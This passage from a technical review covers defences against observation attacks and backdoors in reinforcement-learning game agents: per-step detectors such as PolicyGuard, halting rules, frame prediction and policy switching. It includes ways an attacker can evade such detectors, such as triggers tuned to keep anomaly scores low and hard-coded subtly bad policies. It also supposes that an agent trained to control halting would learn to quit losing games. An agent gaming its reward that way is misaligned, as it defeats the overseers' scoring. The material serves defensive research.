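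There is some evidence of the same trade-off outside games. In a thesis on reinforcement learning controllers for building energy, Kiernan used statistical and time-series analysis to measure how conspicuous different attacks were. Attacks on the controllers could have significant effects, and limiting the size of an attack's alterations made it difficult to detect.

One detector can also miss an attack that another would easily catch. If an attack delayed an agent's usual moves by half a second without changing their order, the agent would miss the ball, but AD3's table would hardly change. A detector that recorded the ball's position alongside each action would be much more likely to catch this.

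An attack that lowers the agent's average return always leaves some statistical evidence, because the lower return is itself a difference from clean play. However, that evidence may be clear only in the score, and by then it is of little use to a defender trying to prevent the loss.

### Scoring single steps

Examining each state the agent receives can reveal an attack sooner. Visual Foresight predicts the next frame and checks whether the agent would choose the same action from the predicted frame as from the real one. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a more general detector, which decides whether a state is an outlier compared with those the agent normally encounters. Outliers can also come from measurement errors or situations new to the agent, so an unusual state is weak evidence of manipulation.

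Backdoors also need monitoring during play because, as Vyas (2025) notes in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a dormant backdoor can pass standard validation before deployment. SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) can identify the steps at which a backdoor was active, but only after the episode has ended. According to *PolicyGuard*, a 2025 method called Plan2Cleanse also needs steps that haven't happened yet when the agent makes its decision. These methods can help a defender investigate or repair an agent after a loss, but they can't protect the agent in the game where the backdoor first appears.

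*PolicyGuard* scores each step as it happens, using only the states and the agent's actions. Guo and Huang designed it for a defender who can't inspect the agent's network but can run the agent in a clean environment first. They collected 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each, whereas AD3 needs 36 games.

A recurrent neural network reads each episode in order and summarises the play up to each step as a list of numbers, h. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these summaries. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction, and the variance is high when the input is unlike anything in the training data. *PolicyGuard* ignores the predicted reward and uses the variance as its score:

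U = k(h, h) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹ΣK⁻¹k

The model stores a limited number of reference points that represent clean play. The function k(h, h′) measures how similar two summaries are, from 0 to 1, with k(h, h) = 1. The vector k contains the similarity of the current step to each reference point, and the matrix K contains the similarities among the reference points. The last term accounts for the model's remaining uncertainty, Σ, about the values at the reference points.

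With one reference point and the last term left out, the score is 1 − k², where k is the similarity. A step with a similarity of 0.88 scores 0.23, and one with 0.14 scores 0.98. A backdoor should raise the score because the agent starts doing things it never did in clean games.

### Borrowed endings

The model's score combines a part for the individual step with a part for the whole episode. The episode part is a problem during play, because the network produces the episode's summary only when it reaches the last step.

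*PolicyGuard* uses pseudo trajectories to fill in the part of the game that has not been played yet. It joins the 50 real steps to steps 51 to 200 of a clean episode recorded earlier. It repeats this with many recorded episodes, calculates the variance at step 50 for each, discards the highest and lowest quarters of these variances and averages the rest. Performance was best with more than 64 recorded endings and declined noticeably with fewer.

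The join is unrealistic. In Pong, the ball may suddenly jump to the other side of the screen. But every step that *PolicyGuard* scores is followed by a similar break, whether or not a backdoor is active, and averaging over many endings makes the result depend less on any one of them.

Guo and Huang tested the method on three Atari games, where the triggers appear in the image, and four two-player robot contests, where the opponent's actions are the trigger. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen infected step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

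| Method | What it needs | Image triggers | Opponent triggers | Hard-coded image triggers | Hard-coded opponent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The agent's action probabilities | 0.900 | Not applicable | 0.482 | Not applicable |
| PolicyCleanse | States and actions | Not applicable | 0.718 | Not applicable | 0.503 |
| SHINE | A complete episode | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| *PolicyGuard* | The game so far and recorded clean episodes | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

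A hard-coded backdoor is a separate losing policy that the attacker bundles with a normal agent and switches on when the trigger appears. It leaves no trace in the normal agent's network, so methods that look for a learned trigger do no better than chance. *PolicyGuard* still works because it depends on what the agent does, whatever the cause. It also beats SHINE on average while using less information, although SHINE did slightly better against the learned backdoor in one contest, a race between four-legged robots (0.781 to 0.766).

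*PolicyGuard* also includes a proof that infected steps have higher scores on average. The proof assumes most of what it needs to show, which is that infected steps lie farther from the reference points than clean ones do. It also infers higher variance from greater distance, which is not valid in general. When reference points lie close together, a step can be farther from all of them and still have a lower variance. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

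### From scores to an alarm

An AUROC of 0.856 means that *PolicyGuard* rates a clean step as more suspicious than an infected one about one time in seven. That is a good result for a single decision, but a game contains thousands. Guo and Huang report that in Pong, against a 2025 backdoor attack called Q-Inception, *PolicyGuard* flagged 75.3% of infected steps and 10.1% of clean ones. At fifteen decisions a second, this is about three false flags every two seconds, so a defender could not halt the game at every flag.

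Combining results from several steps would help. If errors at different steps were independent, an alarm that required five suspicious steps out of seven would catch about 76% of active backdoors within their first seven steps. It would also raise a false alarm roughly once every six minutes. Real errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and an unusual rally may look suspicious throughout. Guo and Huang don't test such a rule.

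Detection within seven steps would still be much faster than AD3, taking about half a second instead of at least 39 seconds. Infected agents usually fail only after at least seven bad actions, so Guo and Huang drew their infected examples only from the first four steps after the trigger. In Pong, the agent can lose at most one point in half a second, so an alarm this fast would leave almost the whole game to play.

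Speed during play also depends on how much computation a method needs. *PolicyGuard* runs about 9% faster than SHINE and slightly slower than STRIP and SCALE-UP, another method borrowed from image classification. A Pong agent has about 67 milliseconds for each decision, and in that time *PolicyGuard* has to evaluate 64 or more possible endings. The reference points keep this manageable because the model doesn't have to make a comparison with every recorded step. The computation needed for preparation is harder to avoid, and Wu and colleagues list efficiency and scalability among the main challenges for security in this field.

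We can't say which detector is better overall because they were tested differently. Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 on observation attacks and measured detection per game, while Guo and Huang tested *PolicyGuard* on backdoors and measured it per step. The two may well complement each other, since several of *PolicyGuard*'s step scores could give an early warning and AD3's action table could confirm a sustained attack. *PolicyGuard* also has limits that matter outside a simulator. Its score held up under random input noise of up to 0.2 but dropped significantly beyond that, and nobody has validated it on real sensors.

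### Attackers who know about the detector

Guo and Huang also tried to defeat their own method. In two of the robot contests, they gave the attacker access to the Gaussian process and had it choose bad actions close enough to normal ones to score about 0.035, the same as clean play. They then tried to train an agent with a backdoor that used these actions.

The agent didn't learn the backdoor when the attacker corrupted 20% of the training, the usual rate, or at rates up to 40%. Above 40% it learned the backdoor but won fewer games without the trigger, which would make a customer suspicious. Its scores when triggered also rose well above the clean level. In this experiment, the attacker couldn't have a working backdoor, a strong agent and a low score at the same time.

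In the second test, on Breakout, the attacker designed an image trigger to keep the variance low. Guo and Huang then updated the Gaussian process before measuring again, and AUROC fell only from 0.869 to 0.837. They suggest the trigger was fitted too closely to the old model. They also point out that a bad action changes the frames that follow, so the game soon departs from normal play even if the trigger looks harmless.

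These results are encouraging, but the defender was the last to adapt, by updating the model, and an attacker with a copy of the final model might do better. The first test's result also depends largely on the difficulty of training an agent to have a subtle backdoor. An attacker could avoid that difficulty by hard-coding a policy that chooses slightly bad actions, without having to raise the poisoning rate or weaken the agent in ordinary games. It is unclear whether actions that look normal enough to escape detection would still be bad enough to lose, and Guo and Huang's experiments don't separate that question from the problem of training.

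## Halting the game when an attack is detected

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop playing. Tekgul and Marchal argue that suspending the game is reasonable wherever it can end in a clear defeat, since an opponent can't win an unfinished game. In Pong, the computer wins when it reaches 21 points, so stopping before then prevents a loss, however badly the agent is playing.

### The suspension experiment

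Tekgul and Marchal tested the idea with the DQN agent in Pong, which played ten games under each of the five attacks at ε = 0.01 and another ten at ε = 0.02. Without a defence, the agent lost all 100 games. With AD3, which compares the agent's sequence of actions with its usual behaviour in games without an attack, it lost no games at either value of ε. No other defence they tested did as well at ε = 0.02. At that value, the hardened SA-MDP agent lost nearly every game, and an agent using Visual Foresight lost every game under two of the attacks.

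Tekgul and Marchal write that an episode ends in a loss if the computer reaches 21 first "or" AD3 raises no alarm, but they must mean "and". With "or", every win without an alarm would count as a loss, and the losing rate without an attack would be close to 1.0 instead of the 0.0 they report. An alarm therefore prevents a loss even when the agent is trailing 0–20. They don't report the scores at which the alarms came.

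The undefended agent lost every attacked game, so the losing rate with AD3 is the share of attacks that AD3 missed. At ε = 0.01, the losing rate of 0.0 mostly repeats the perfect recall from the detection tests. The result at ε = 0.02 shows that AD3 also catches stronger attacks in Pong. But a detector that raised an alarm at the first step of every game would also score 0.0, with or without an attack, because a game that the agent abandons doesn't count as a loss, even if there was no reason to abandon it.

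Reporting wins, losses and halted games separately would avoid this problem. AD3 raised an alarm in every attacked game, so the agent halted them all and won or lost none. If the rules gave half a point for a halted game, the agent would score five points out of ten. If they treated halting as a forfeit, its losing rate would be 1.0, the same as with no defence.

The sample is also small. If the true losing rate is q and the games are independent, the probability of ten games without a loss is (1 − q)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.26, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the losing rate is about 26%. Pooling all 100 attacked games lowers the limit to about 3%, but that assumes every attack is equally easy to detect at both bounds.

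Tekgul and Marchal present the experiment as an example of combining detection with a method that maintains the agent's performance, but they tested each defence only on its own.

### When halting is worth the cost

Suspending a game can cost time, points or the whole result. An operator who wants to keep the expected cost low should suspend the game when

p × Δ × L > C

Here p is the probability that an attack is under way, given the alarm. Δ is how much the attack adds to the agent's risk of losing if it plays on, L is the harm from a loss, and C is the harm from suspending the game.

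The probability p depends on the detector and on how common attacks are:

p = bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

In this formula, b is the share of games under attack, R is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and F is the share of clean games that raise one. Suppose 1% of games are under attack, the detector catches every attack, and 1% of clean games raise a false alarm. In 10,000 games, the 100 attacked games produce 100 alarms and the 9,900 clean games produce 99. Only about half the alarms are real, even though the detector is right in at least 99% of both attacked and clean games.

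Whether a 50% chance of an attack justifies halting depends on how much the agent gives up by halting. Suppose an agent wins every clean game, as the DQN agent did in Pong, and an attack raises its risk of losing to 90%, so Δ is 0.9. If a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss zero, L is 1. If halting leads to a replay, the agent gives up only some time and trouble, counted here as 0.05 points. If the halted game is scored as a draw, the agent gets half a point less than for a win, and if it is scored as a forfeit, a full point less.

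| Share of games under attack | Share of alarms that are real | p × Δ × L | If the game is replayed (C = 0.05) | If it counts as a draw (C = 0.5) | If it counts as a forfeit (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.08 | Halt | Play on | Play on |
| 1% | 50% | 0.45 | Halt | Play on | Play on |
| 10% | 92% | 0.83 | Halt | Halt | Play on |

In the last column, C equals L. Since neither p nor Δ can exceed 1, their product can't make the left side larger than the right, so no alarm justifies halting, however reliable it is. Even an agent that is certainly under attack has a 10% chance of winning if it continues, and none if it halts. The operator would need a reason to halt other than the game's result, such as keeping an intruder out of the rest of the system.

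F is probably the least certain number in a real case. AD3 raised no false alarms in Pong, but if Tekgul and Marchal used only ten clean games for each agent, F could still be as high as 26%. If 1% of games were attacked, only about one alarm in 27 would then be real, far too few to justify giving up half a point.

Δ changes as the game goes on. An agent leading 20–3 needs one more point and may well get it despite the attack. An agent trailing 3–20 will probably lose even if the attack stops, so a pause achieves little unless the rules also cancel the score. An operator can wait after the first alarm to see whether the evidence gets stronger, but if the attack is real, the agent loses points while the operator waits.

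### Rules on unfinished games

In the slides for their paper, Tekgul and Marchal write that the victim could "suspend/forfeit" the episode, as if the two were interchangeable. In official competitions, suspending and forfeiting usually have very different results, and a player can seldom choose between them.

Chess has the most detailed rules. The International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) cover games played over the board. A player who resigns loses unless the opponent has no possible way to checkmate. A player may stop the clock only to ask for the arbiter's help. The arbiter then decides when play restarts and must penalise a player who had no valid reason to stop. A chess agent could therefore use an alarm as grounds for calling the arbiter, but it has no right to suspend the game on its own.

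The Laws also include guidelines for adjourned games, which the players finish later. The player whose turn it is writes down a move in secret, and the arbiter keeps it in a sealed envelope marked with the position and the time each player has used. Play resumes from that point, and a player who returns too late normally loses. An adjournment gives an operator time to find and remove an attack, but the opponent keeps any advantage already gained.

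Voiding a game favours an agent that has fallen behind. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, players start a new game if the pieces were set up wrongly at the start. If they began with the colours reversed, they start again only if they have made fewer than ten moves. After an illegal move, they return to the position just before it. An observation attack doesn't fit any of these cases, because the board is correct and the moves the attack causes the agent to make are legal. The arbiter would have to look for a comparable situation in the Laws, as the preface recommends when no article settles a case.

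Stopping without permission is especially risky online. Under FIDE's regulations for internet chess, a disconnected player's clock keeps running. A player who doesn't return before it runs out loses, unless the event has a different rule or the opponent can't checkmate. An agent that cuts its own connection after an alarm would lose the same way. The arbiter, however, can interrupt a game for any reason, or give a player more time after an outside disturbance.

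The outcome may also depend on whose equipment failed. The European Chess Union's *Tournament Regulations* for online play make players responsible for their own connections and software, and a player who doesn't meet these requirements can't claim a restart because of a technical problem. Similarly, *Disconnects*, KittyTrouble's notice to Chess.com tournament players, gives the loss by default to a player whose own connection fails, but replaying the game is preferred if the website's servers are at fault. By analogy, an agent would have a good claim to a replay if someone had tampered with the pictures on the game server, but a weaker one if the attacker had broken into the operator's own computer.

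Go gives a player even fewer ways to halt a game without losing. The Japanese rules of 1989, which Baduk World (1989) reproduces in English, allow a game to end with "no result" only if the same whole-board position recurs and both players agree. Giving up counts as resignation, and breaking the rules means an immediate loss. *The Japanese Rules*, by Hansen, Jasiek and Wedd, reproduces the same text with a commentary and names the two Japanese Go organisations that issued it, the Nihon Ki-in and the Kansai Ki-in.

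Video game leagues have to deal with software failures more often, and some of their rules take the score into account. In League of Legends, each of two teams tries to destroy the nexus, the main structure in the other's base. Riot Games' *2020 Official Rules* (2020) list four ways for a game to end: a team destroys the other's nexus, a team surrenders, a team forfeits, or officials award a team the victory.

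A crash in 2018 shows how officials can use that last option. Echo Fox were leading Clutch Gaming by seven defensive towers to none and by 10,000 gold, the game's currency, when the game crashed. According to Riot Games' *Explaining the Echo Fox vs Clutch Gaming Ruling* (2018), the head referee had to decide whether the losing team "cannot avoid defeat to a degree of reasonable certainty". He decided that Echo Fox should get the win, but only if officials couldn't recover the game with Chronobreak, the league's tool for restoring an earlier moment of play. Dot Esports reported that he judged a Clutch Gaming comeback highly unlikely but didn't claim it was impossible.

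This rule makes sense for a crash that affects both teams equally, but if an attack created the lead, the rule would give the attacker the win. A defender would have to convince the referee, probably quickly, that the lead came from tampering.

Several rules also favour an early alarm, including the ten-move limit in chess. PlayVS's *League of Legends Rulebook*, written for a school league, recognises a "game of record" once there are signs that play has properly begun, such as a first attack or two minutes on the timer. After that, officials can restart the game only in limited circumstances. The LEC (2024), the *League of Legends* championship for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also has separate rules for remaking a game before and after this point. A detector that needs a long opening to gather evidence could miss the period when a restart is easiest to get.

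### Alarms that an opponent provokes

If games are cancelled when an attack is detected, an opponent who is losing fairly can benefit from setting off the detector. If an unfamiliar style of play can set off AD3 by accident, an opponent may be able to do it on purpose. This should be easier than beating the agent, because the opponent only has to make the agent play differently, without necessarily playing worse. Tekgul and Marchal's experiments don't show how often a human could trigger a false alarm deliberately.

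Suppose the opponent in a two-player game of Pong trails 3–18 and has a 1% chance of winning. A replay between equal players would raise that chance to 50%. Even if officials recognised nine out of ten provoked alarms and awarded those games to the agent, the opponent would still win about 5% of the time by provoking one, compared with 1% by playing on. Losing the game is little punishment for a player who was about to lose anyway, so the penalty has to extend beyond the game to deter provoked alarms. FIDE's arbiters, for example, can exclude a player from later rounds or expel them from the competition.

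The table compares how several rules affect an agent that is behind because of a real attack, and an opponent who is behind after fair play and provokes an alarm.

| What happens to the halted game | Agent behind because of an attack | Opponent behind after fair play |
|---|---|---|
| The side that halted forfeits | Loses | Wins |
| The players start again | Starts level | Starts level |
| Each side gets half a point | Gains half a point | Gains half a point |
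| Play resumes from the same position | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| The side in front receives the win | Loses | Loses |
| Play returns to the position before the trouble began | Recovers its earlier position | Stays behind |

Most of the rules that save the agent from losing to an attack can also save an opponent who is losing. Returning to an earlier position looks like the best compromise, since it undoes the attack's damage but gives little to an opponent who was already losing when the strange play began. Chess does this after an illegal move, and Chronobreak makes it possible in League of Legends. In a game like Pong, the software could allow it by saving the complete game state every few seconds.

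This approach requires a good estimate of when the attack started. The alarm is a poor guide because AD3 may raise it hundreds of steps later. An opponent could also exploit the rule by playing strangely from the beginning as insurance, so that any alarm would return the game to 0–0.

The agent's own side also has a reason to misuse the halt. An operator could make the detector more sensitive whenever the agent fell behind. If the agent could decide when to halt, and training gave it zero for a halted game and −21 for a heavy defeat, it would presumably learn to halt games it was losing. Officials could prevent this by locking the detector's settings before the game and running the detector themselves.

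Chess arbiters already have to judge whether a player had a valid reason to stop the game. ECU Magazine (2024) describes a player who stopped the clock before placing her rook properly. When the arbiter questioned her, she more or less admitted that she wanted time to put it on the right square. The arbiter ruled that she had no valid reason to stop and was liable to a penalty.

FIDE's online regulations also allow penalties for players who make unreasonable claims or call the arbiter without good reason. An agent whose alarms were wrong half the time could soon receive several penalties. C would then rise with each false alarm, even if the arbiter never stopped a game.

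### After the game stops

A replay helps only if the attack can't happen again. For an observation attack, this means finding out how the attacker reached the agent's input and closing that route. Otherwise, a universal perturbation will work just as well in the new game. Moving a backdoored agent to a clean computer won't remove the backdoor. An opponent using an adversarial policy can also play the same moves again.

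A human could take over from the agent and finish the game. This removes both the corrupted input and any fault in the network, if the human sees the true state of the game. It makes more sense in a slow game than in a fast one like Pong. It also gives up the agent's skill, so a human who replaces a much stronger chess program may lose a position that the program would have won.

Competition rules don't usually let another player or program take over a game. FIDE's online regulations forbid players from using outside advice or pretending to be someone else. Some contests allow substitutes, but mainly when a player can't continue. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets a substitute finish a deceased player's games in team events. In PlayVS matches, only players listed on a team's bench can substitute. A tournament for AI agents could similarly have each operator name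 a human or a second program as a substitute in advance.

Keeping a record is useful whether or not the game stops. Online chess platforms already record every move and clock time. An agent's operator should also save each frame the agent received, the detector's scores and a copy of the network. After an observation attack, the saved frames will differ from the ones the game produced, which is direct evidence of tampering. Investigators can then run the network on both versions to find where the tampering changed its moves. If the opponent used only legal moves, the two sets of frames will match, and the record will show unusual play but won't prove that it was deliberate.

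Someone other than the two sides should decide what happened. FIDE's (2021) fair play rules for supervised online events allow organisers to give the chief arbiter or a panel of experts the final decision on whether a player loses the game for suspected cheating. The accused player can still appeal against wider sanctions.

An operator who can't halt without forfeiting may do best to report the alarm, play on and save the evidence. FIDE's online regulations normally let players appeal against a game's result, even one the platform has set and the arbiter has approved. But under the Go rules that Baduk World reproduces, nobody can change a result once both players have confirmed it, so the operator would have to raise the matter before accepting the loss.

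## Restoring good play while the attack continues

If stopping would forfeit the game, the agent has to keep playing while the attacker alters what it sees. Recovery has to work one decision at a time, and a Pong agent makes about fifteen decisions a second. The best-known method replaces the picture the agent receives with a prediction of what it should have looked like.

### Acting on a predicted frame

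Consecutive frames of a game are closely related. If the ball was moving up and to the right a moment ago and the agent has just pressed "down", most of the next frame follows from that. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a defence on this regularity. At each step, Visual Foresight works as follows:

1. A prediction network takes the last few frames, along with the actions the agent chose, and predicts the current frame.
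2. The agent's policy computes its action probabilities twice, once from the received frame and once from the predicted frame.
3. The defence adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise, it acts on the received one.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.1 to moving up, 0.1 to staying still and 0.8 to moving down when it uses the received frame. With the predicted frame, it assigns 0.7 to moving up, 0.1 to staying still and 0.2 to moving down. The total difference is 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. If the threshold were 0.5, the agent would use the predicted frame and probably move up.

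The prediction network has to learn each game separately. Lin and colleagues trained it on a million frames per game, recorded while the agent chose a random action 30% of the time. The random actions presumably exposed it to positions a good player avoids. The network learned to predict one step ahead, then three, then five. Training needs no examples of attacks, so the defence isn't limited to attacks the defender already knows.

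The method relies on the attacker designing the alteration to mislead the policy rather than the prediction network. Lin and colleagues accept that some earlier frames may be corrupted too, but expect this to have little effect on the prediction.

Visual Foresight was tested with DQN agents on five Atari games, including Pong and Freeway, at ε = 0.003, a little under one grey level. With half the steps under attack, it compared favourably with three detectors from image classification at finding the alterations that changed the agent's action. The difference between the two sets of probabilities also stayed informative when the attack lasted 200 consecutive frames.

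To test recovery, Lin and colleagues varied the share of attacked steps from none to all and averaged the rewards over five games. The agent kept performing well even when a large share of its steps were attacked. An agent that detected attacks in the same way but responded with random actions did much worse, so the predicted frames contributed useful information. However, the experiment measured rewards, not wins and losses.

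### Visual Foresight in the Pong test bed

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the defence for their own agents, predicting every fourth frame from three earlier ones. They also changed how it compares actions. Their version chooses one action from the received frames and another with the predicted frame, then compares the two using the Q-values for the prediction. If the second action's Q-value is more than 0.01 higher, the agent takes that action.

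Suppose an agent can move up or down. The received frames would lead it to move down, but the prediction gives a Q of 0.8 for up and 0.5 for down. Moving down has a Q 0.3 lower, so the agent moves up.

The table shows average returns in Pong, with losing rates in brackets. Tekgul and Marchal give losing rates only for the two smaller bounds.

| ε | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
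| 0.01 | 21.0 (0.0) | 0.7 (0.0) | 0.4 (0.2) | −19.7 (1.0) | −21.0 (1.0) |
| 0.02 | 21.0 (0.0) | 9.4 (0.0) | 5.3 (0.3) | −19.7 (1.0) | −20.5 (1.0) |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −20.0 | −21.0 |

Visual Foresight fully restores the agent's play under FGSM, even at a bound well above the one at which the hardened SA-MDP agent collapses. Against OSFW and OSFW(U), it's hardly better than no defence. Against UAP-S at ε = 0.01, it recovers only about half of the 42 points the attack took away, leaving the agent roughly level with the computer, though Tekgul and Marchal call the defence effective against this attack.

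The losing rate of 0.0 and the average of 0.7 can't come from the same ten finished games, because a win is worth at least +1. The figures for UAP-O at ε = 0.02 also conflict. Three losses in ten games and a mean of 5.3 require a standard deviation of at least 4.1, but the reported value is 3.9. Games that stopped early could explain the first conflict but not the second, because a lost game always has a return of −1 or less.

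The returns and losing rates therefore probably come from separate sets of games. If all ten games that averaged 0.7 finished, the agent lost at least one. Its true losing rate under UAP-S at ε = 0.01 could be well above zero.

Doubling the bound from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the return under UAP-S from 0.7 to 9.4. A larger alteration may produce worse actions, which the comparison detects more easily. If so, an attacker facing this defence could do more damage by changing the picture less.

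The same division between attacks appears in Freeway. At ε = 0.05, the defended agent scores 29.0 under UAP-S and 23.9 under UAP-O, but only 1.0 under OSFW and zero under OSFW(U). When nobody attacks, the defence slightly lowers the return, from 34.0 to 32.0, probably because the agent sometimes acts on an inaccurate prediction instead of a good frame.

### When the prediction is corrupted too

The agent in the test bed acts on four frames at a time, and Visual Foresight replaces only the last one. Tekgul and Marchal point out that universal perturbations alter each frame as it arrives, so the altered frames go into the agent's memory. The defence therefore predicts the replacement from altered frames, and the other three frames the agent acts on are altered too.

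The predicted frame may also contain part of the alteration. A prediction network learns to copy whatever stays still, such as the background, so it might also copy a fixed alteration. If the predicted frame gives a Q of 0.6 for up and 0.7 for down, down has the higher Q in both the observed and predicted frames. The difference is zero, so the defence detects nothing and the agent moves the wrong way.

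This could explain why the defence works so well against FGSM, which calculates a new alteration for each state and leaves no fixed pattern to copy. The size of the alteration may matter too. UAP-S and UAP-O search for the smallest alteration that works, and their patterns are smaller than those of OSFW and OSFW(U) at the same ε. A large, fixed alteration would then be the hardest to counter by prediction, which fits the results at ε = 0.01. Tekgul and Marchal don't test either explanation, and instead point to the accuracy of the prediction network and the choice of threshold.

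Lin and colleagues considered an attacker who starts a few steps early to corrupt the frames used for prediction. They argued that this attack would be easier to spot because the attacker would have to alter more steps than necessary. However, adding a universal perturbation to every frame takes almost no effort, so attackers have little reason to limit how many steps they alter.

A more accurate prediction network would help, but only up to a point. In Pong, Lin and colleagues compared versions of the network from different stages of training and found that better predictions improved detection. But they measured accuracy on ordinary play. A network could predict the next frame accurately from clean frames and still reproduce an alteration that appears in all of its inputs.

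### Cleaning the picture

A defender can also try to remove the alteration from the received frame. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, a paper on image classification, describes the general method, called purification. One system cleans the altered picture and another classifies the result. In a game, the policy takes the place of the classifier. The filters that Mohan and colleagues averaged for their driving agent work this way, and they restored about half of the reward lost to FGSM on the simulated highway.

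*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls diffusion models a natural choice for f. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by gradually removing the noise. To purify a frame, the defender adds random noise, which helps drown out the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes the noise. Ideally, the result looks like an ordinary frame from the game.

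*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) applies this to game states. The agent adds a small amount of noise to the received picture and has the model produce several cleaned versions, each of which could be the true state. It does this during both training and play, so the policy learns to work with cleaned pictures.

An agent with several cleaned versions of the picture can choose cautiously. Suppose up has a Q of 0.9 in one cleaned picture and 0.1 in another, while down has 0.5 and 0.4. Up has the higher average, but a cautious agent that couldn't tell which picture was correct would choose down because its lowest value is higher.

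The paper reports promising results, but the method may be too slow for a fast game. A Pong agent has only 67 milliseconds for each decision, including computing its action. More cleaning steps didn't hurt performance but took longer. The standard type of diffusion model is less suitable for real-time decisions, while a second type offers a different balance between speed and robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also mentions a newer method that cleans a picture in a single step and reportedly stays robust, though that result is for images, not games.

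Besides being fast, a cleaning method for Pong must put the ball in the right place, which is difficult because the ball covers just a few pixels. A model could produce a realistic frame with the ball in the wrong place, and the agent would miss the ball just as it would under attack. A cleaning method should therefore be judged by the agent's subsequent actions rather than by how realistic its frames look.

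Attackers can also use diffusion models. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to guide attacks on what an agent observes. It also cites a 2022 defence that combines detection with denoising, and DMBP, a 2024 defence that uses a diffusion model as a predictor. If an altered frame looks like ordinary play, a model trained to restore ordinary frames may leave the alteration in place.

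### Going back to the last trusted frame

A simpler option is to ignore suspicious frames and keep using the last one that seemed clean. This needs no extra network, but the stored frame soon goes out of date. If the ball takes one second to cross the 84-pixel screen, it moves 5.6 pixels between decisions. After three decisions, the stored frame shows the ball about 17 pixels behind its true position.

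The age of the stored frame depends on how often the attacker alters frames. If the attacker alters each frame independently with probability q, and the detector makes no mistakes, the last clean frame is on average q/(1 − q) steps old. That is one step when q is 0.5 and nine steps, or 0.6 seconds, when q is 0.9. If the attacker alters every frame, the stored frame keeps getting older.

The agent could also use the last trusted frame to predict the next one, then use that prediction to make another. Lee and Havens, in later work on policy switching, call such a predicted frame a "surrogate observation". Starting from a clean frame would prevent the corruption that defeats Visual Foresight, but small errors would build up with each prediction. The network that Lin and colleagues trained predicted at most five steps ahead, about a third of a second. It also received the agent's actions but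 not the opponent's, so an unexpected move by a human opponent would make its predictions less accurate.

Both methods depend on fast detection. AD3 cannot raise an alarm in Pong until step 580, and by then the agent may have no recent clean frame left. A detector that scores each step separately would suit both methods much better.

### Switching to another policy

The agent can also switch to a policy that plays well despite manipulated observations, rather than repairing them. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) proposed the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH), a controller with one policy for normal conditions, a second for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them.

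The master policy doesn't look at the picture. It uses the advantage, which measures whether things are going better or worse than expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the value the agent estimated before acting, and V(s′) is its estimate afterward. If the agent estimated 0.6, received −1 and now estimates zero, the advantage is −1.6. Repeated negative advantages suggest that the current policy no longer suits the conditions, even if every frame looks normal. In this model, the attacker can corrupt the observations but not the rewards.

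Using two policies also prevents the attack from distorting what the agent learns about normal play. Let V₀ be the expected value in normal conditions and V₁ the lower value under attack. Let m be the probability that a clean step follows another clean step, and n the probability that a clean step follows an attacked one. A single policy learns an average of both conditions, and its estimate for normal play is too low by

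(V₀ − V₁)(1 − m)/(1 − m + n)

The value estimate for a policy reserved for normal conditions is too low by only (V₀ − V₁)(1 − m). Suppose V₀ − V₁ is 100, m is 0.995 and n is 0.005. Half of all steps are then under attack, in stretches averaging 200 steps, and the error is 50 with one policy but 0.5 with two. If m and n are both 0.5, half of the steps are still under attack, but the attacks come at random and the error is 50 with one policy or two. So a second policy helps most when attacks come in long stretches.

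Experiments on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, showed the same pattern. In one set, Havens and colleagues told the controller when an attack was under way, so it did not have to detect attacks itself. The figures below are average returns, scaled so that the best is about 1.

| Attack pattern | One policy, during training with attacks | Two policies, during training with attacks | One policy, tested without attacks | Two policies, tested without attacks |
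|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stretches (m = 0.995, n = 0.005) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| At random (m = n = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

With long attacks, the second policy more than doubled the return during training, but the return was still far below normal. The near-perfect 0.99 comes from tests without an attack, so it measures how well the agent kept its normal skill, not how well it played under attack.

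Havens and colleagues then let the master policy work out for itself whether it was under attack, with 5,000 attacked steps followed by 10,000 clean ones. After some initial learning, it used different policies in the two periods, with few exceptions. They acknowledge a delay in detecting attacks, because the agent must first receive an unexpected reward. The attacks were also fairly crude, since they only added random noise or a constant shift to the readings and weren't tailored to the policy.

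*Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens et al., 2019) tested the controller in a simple 21-by-21 grid, where the agent has to reach the centre. One attack mirrored the agent's observed position, so an agent on the left received a position on the right and walked away from the goal. The second policy learned to do the opposite of what the false position suggested. This is encouraging for defending against universal perturbations, which are also consistent from one state to the next. However, learning to interpret thousands of altered pixels is much harder than learning to reverse left and right.

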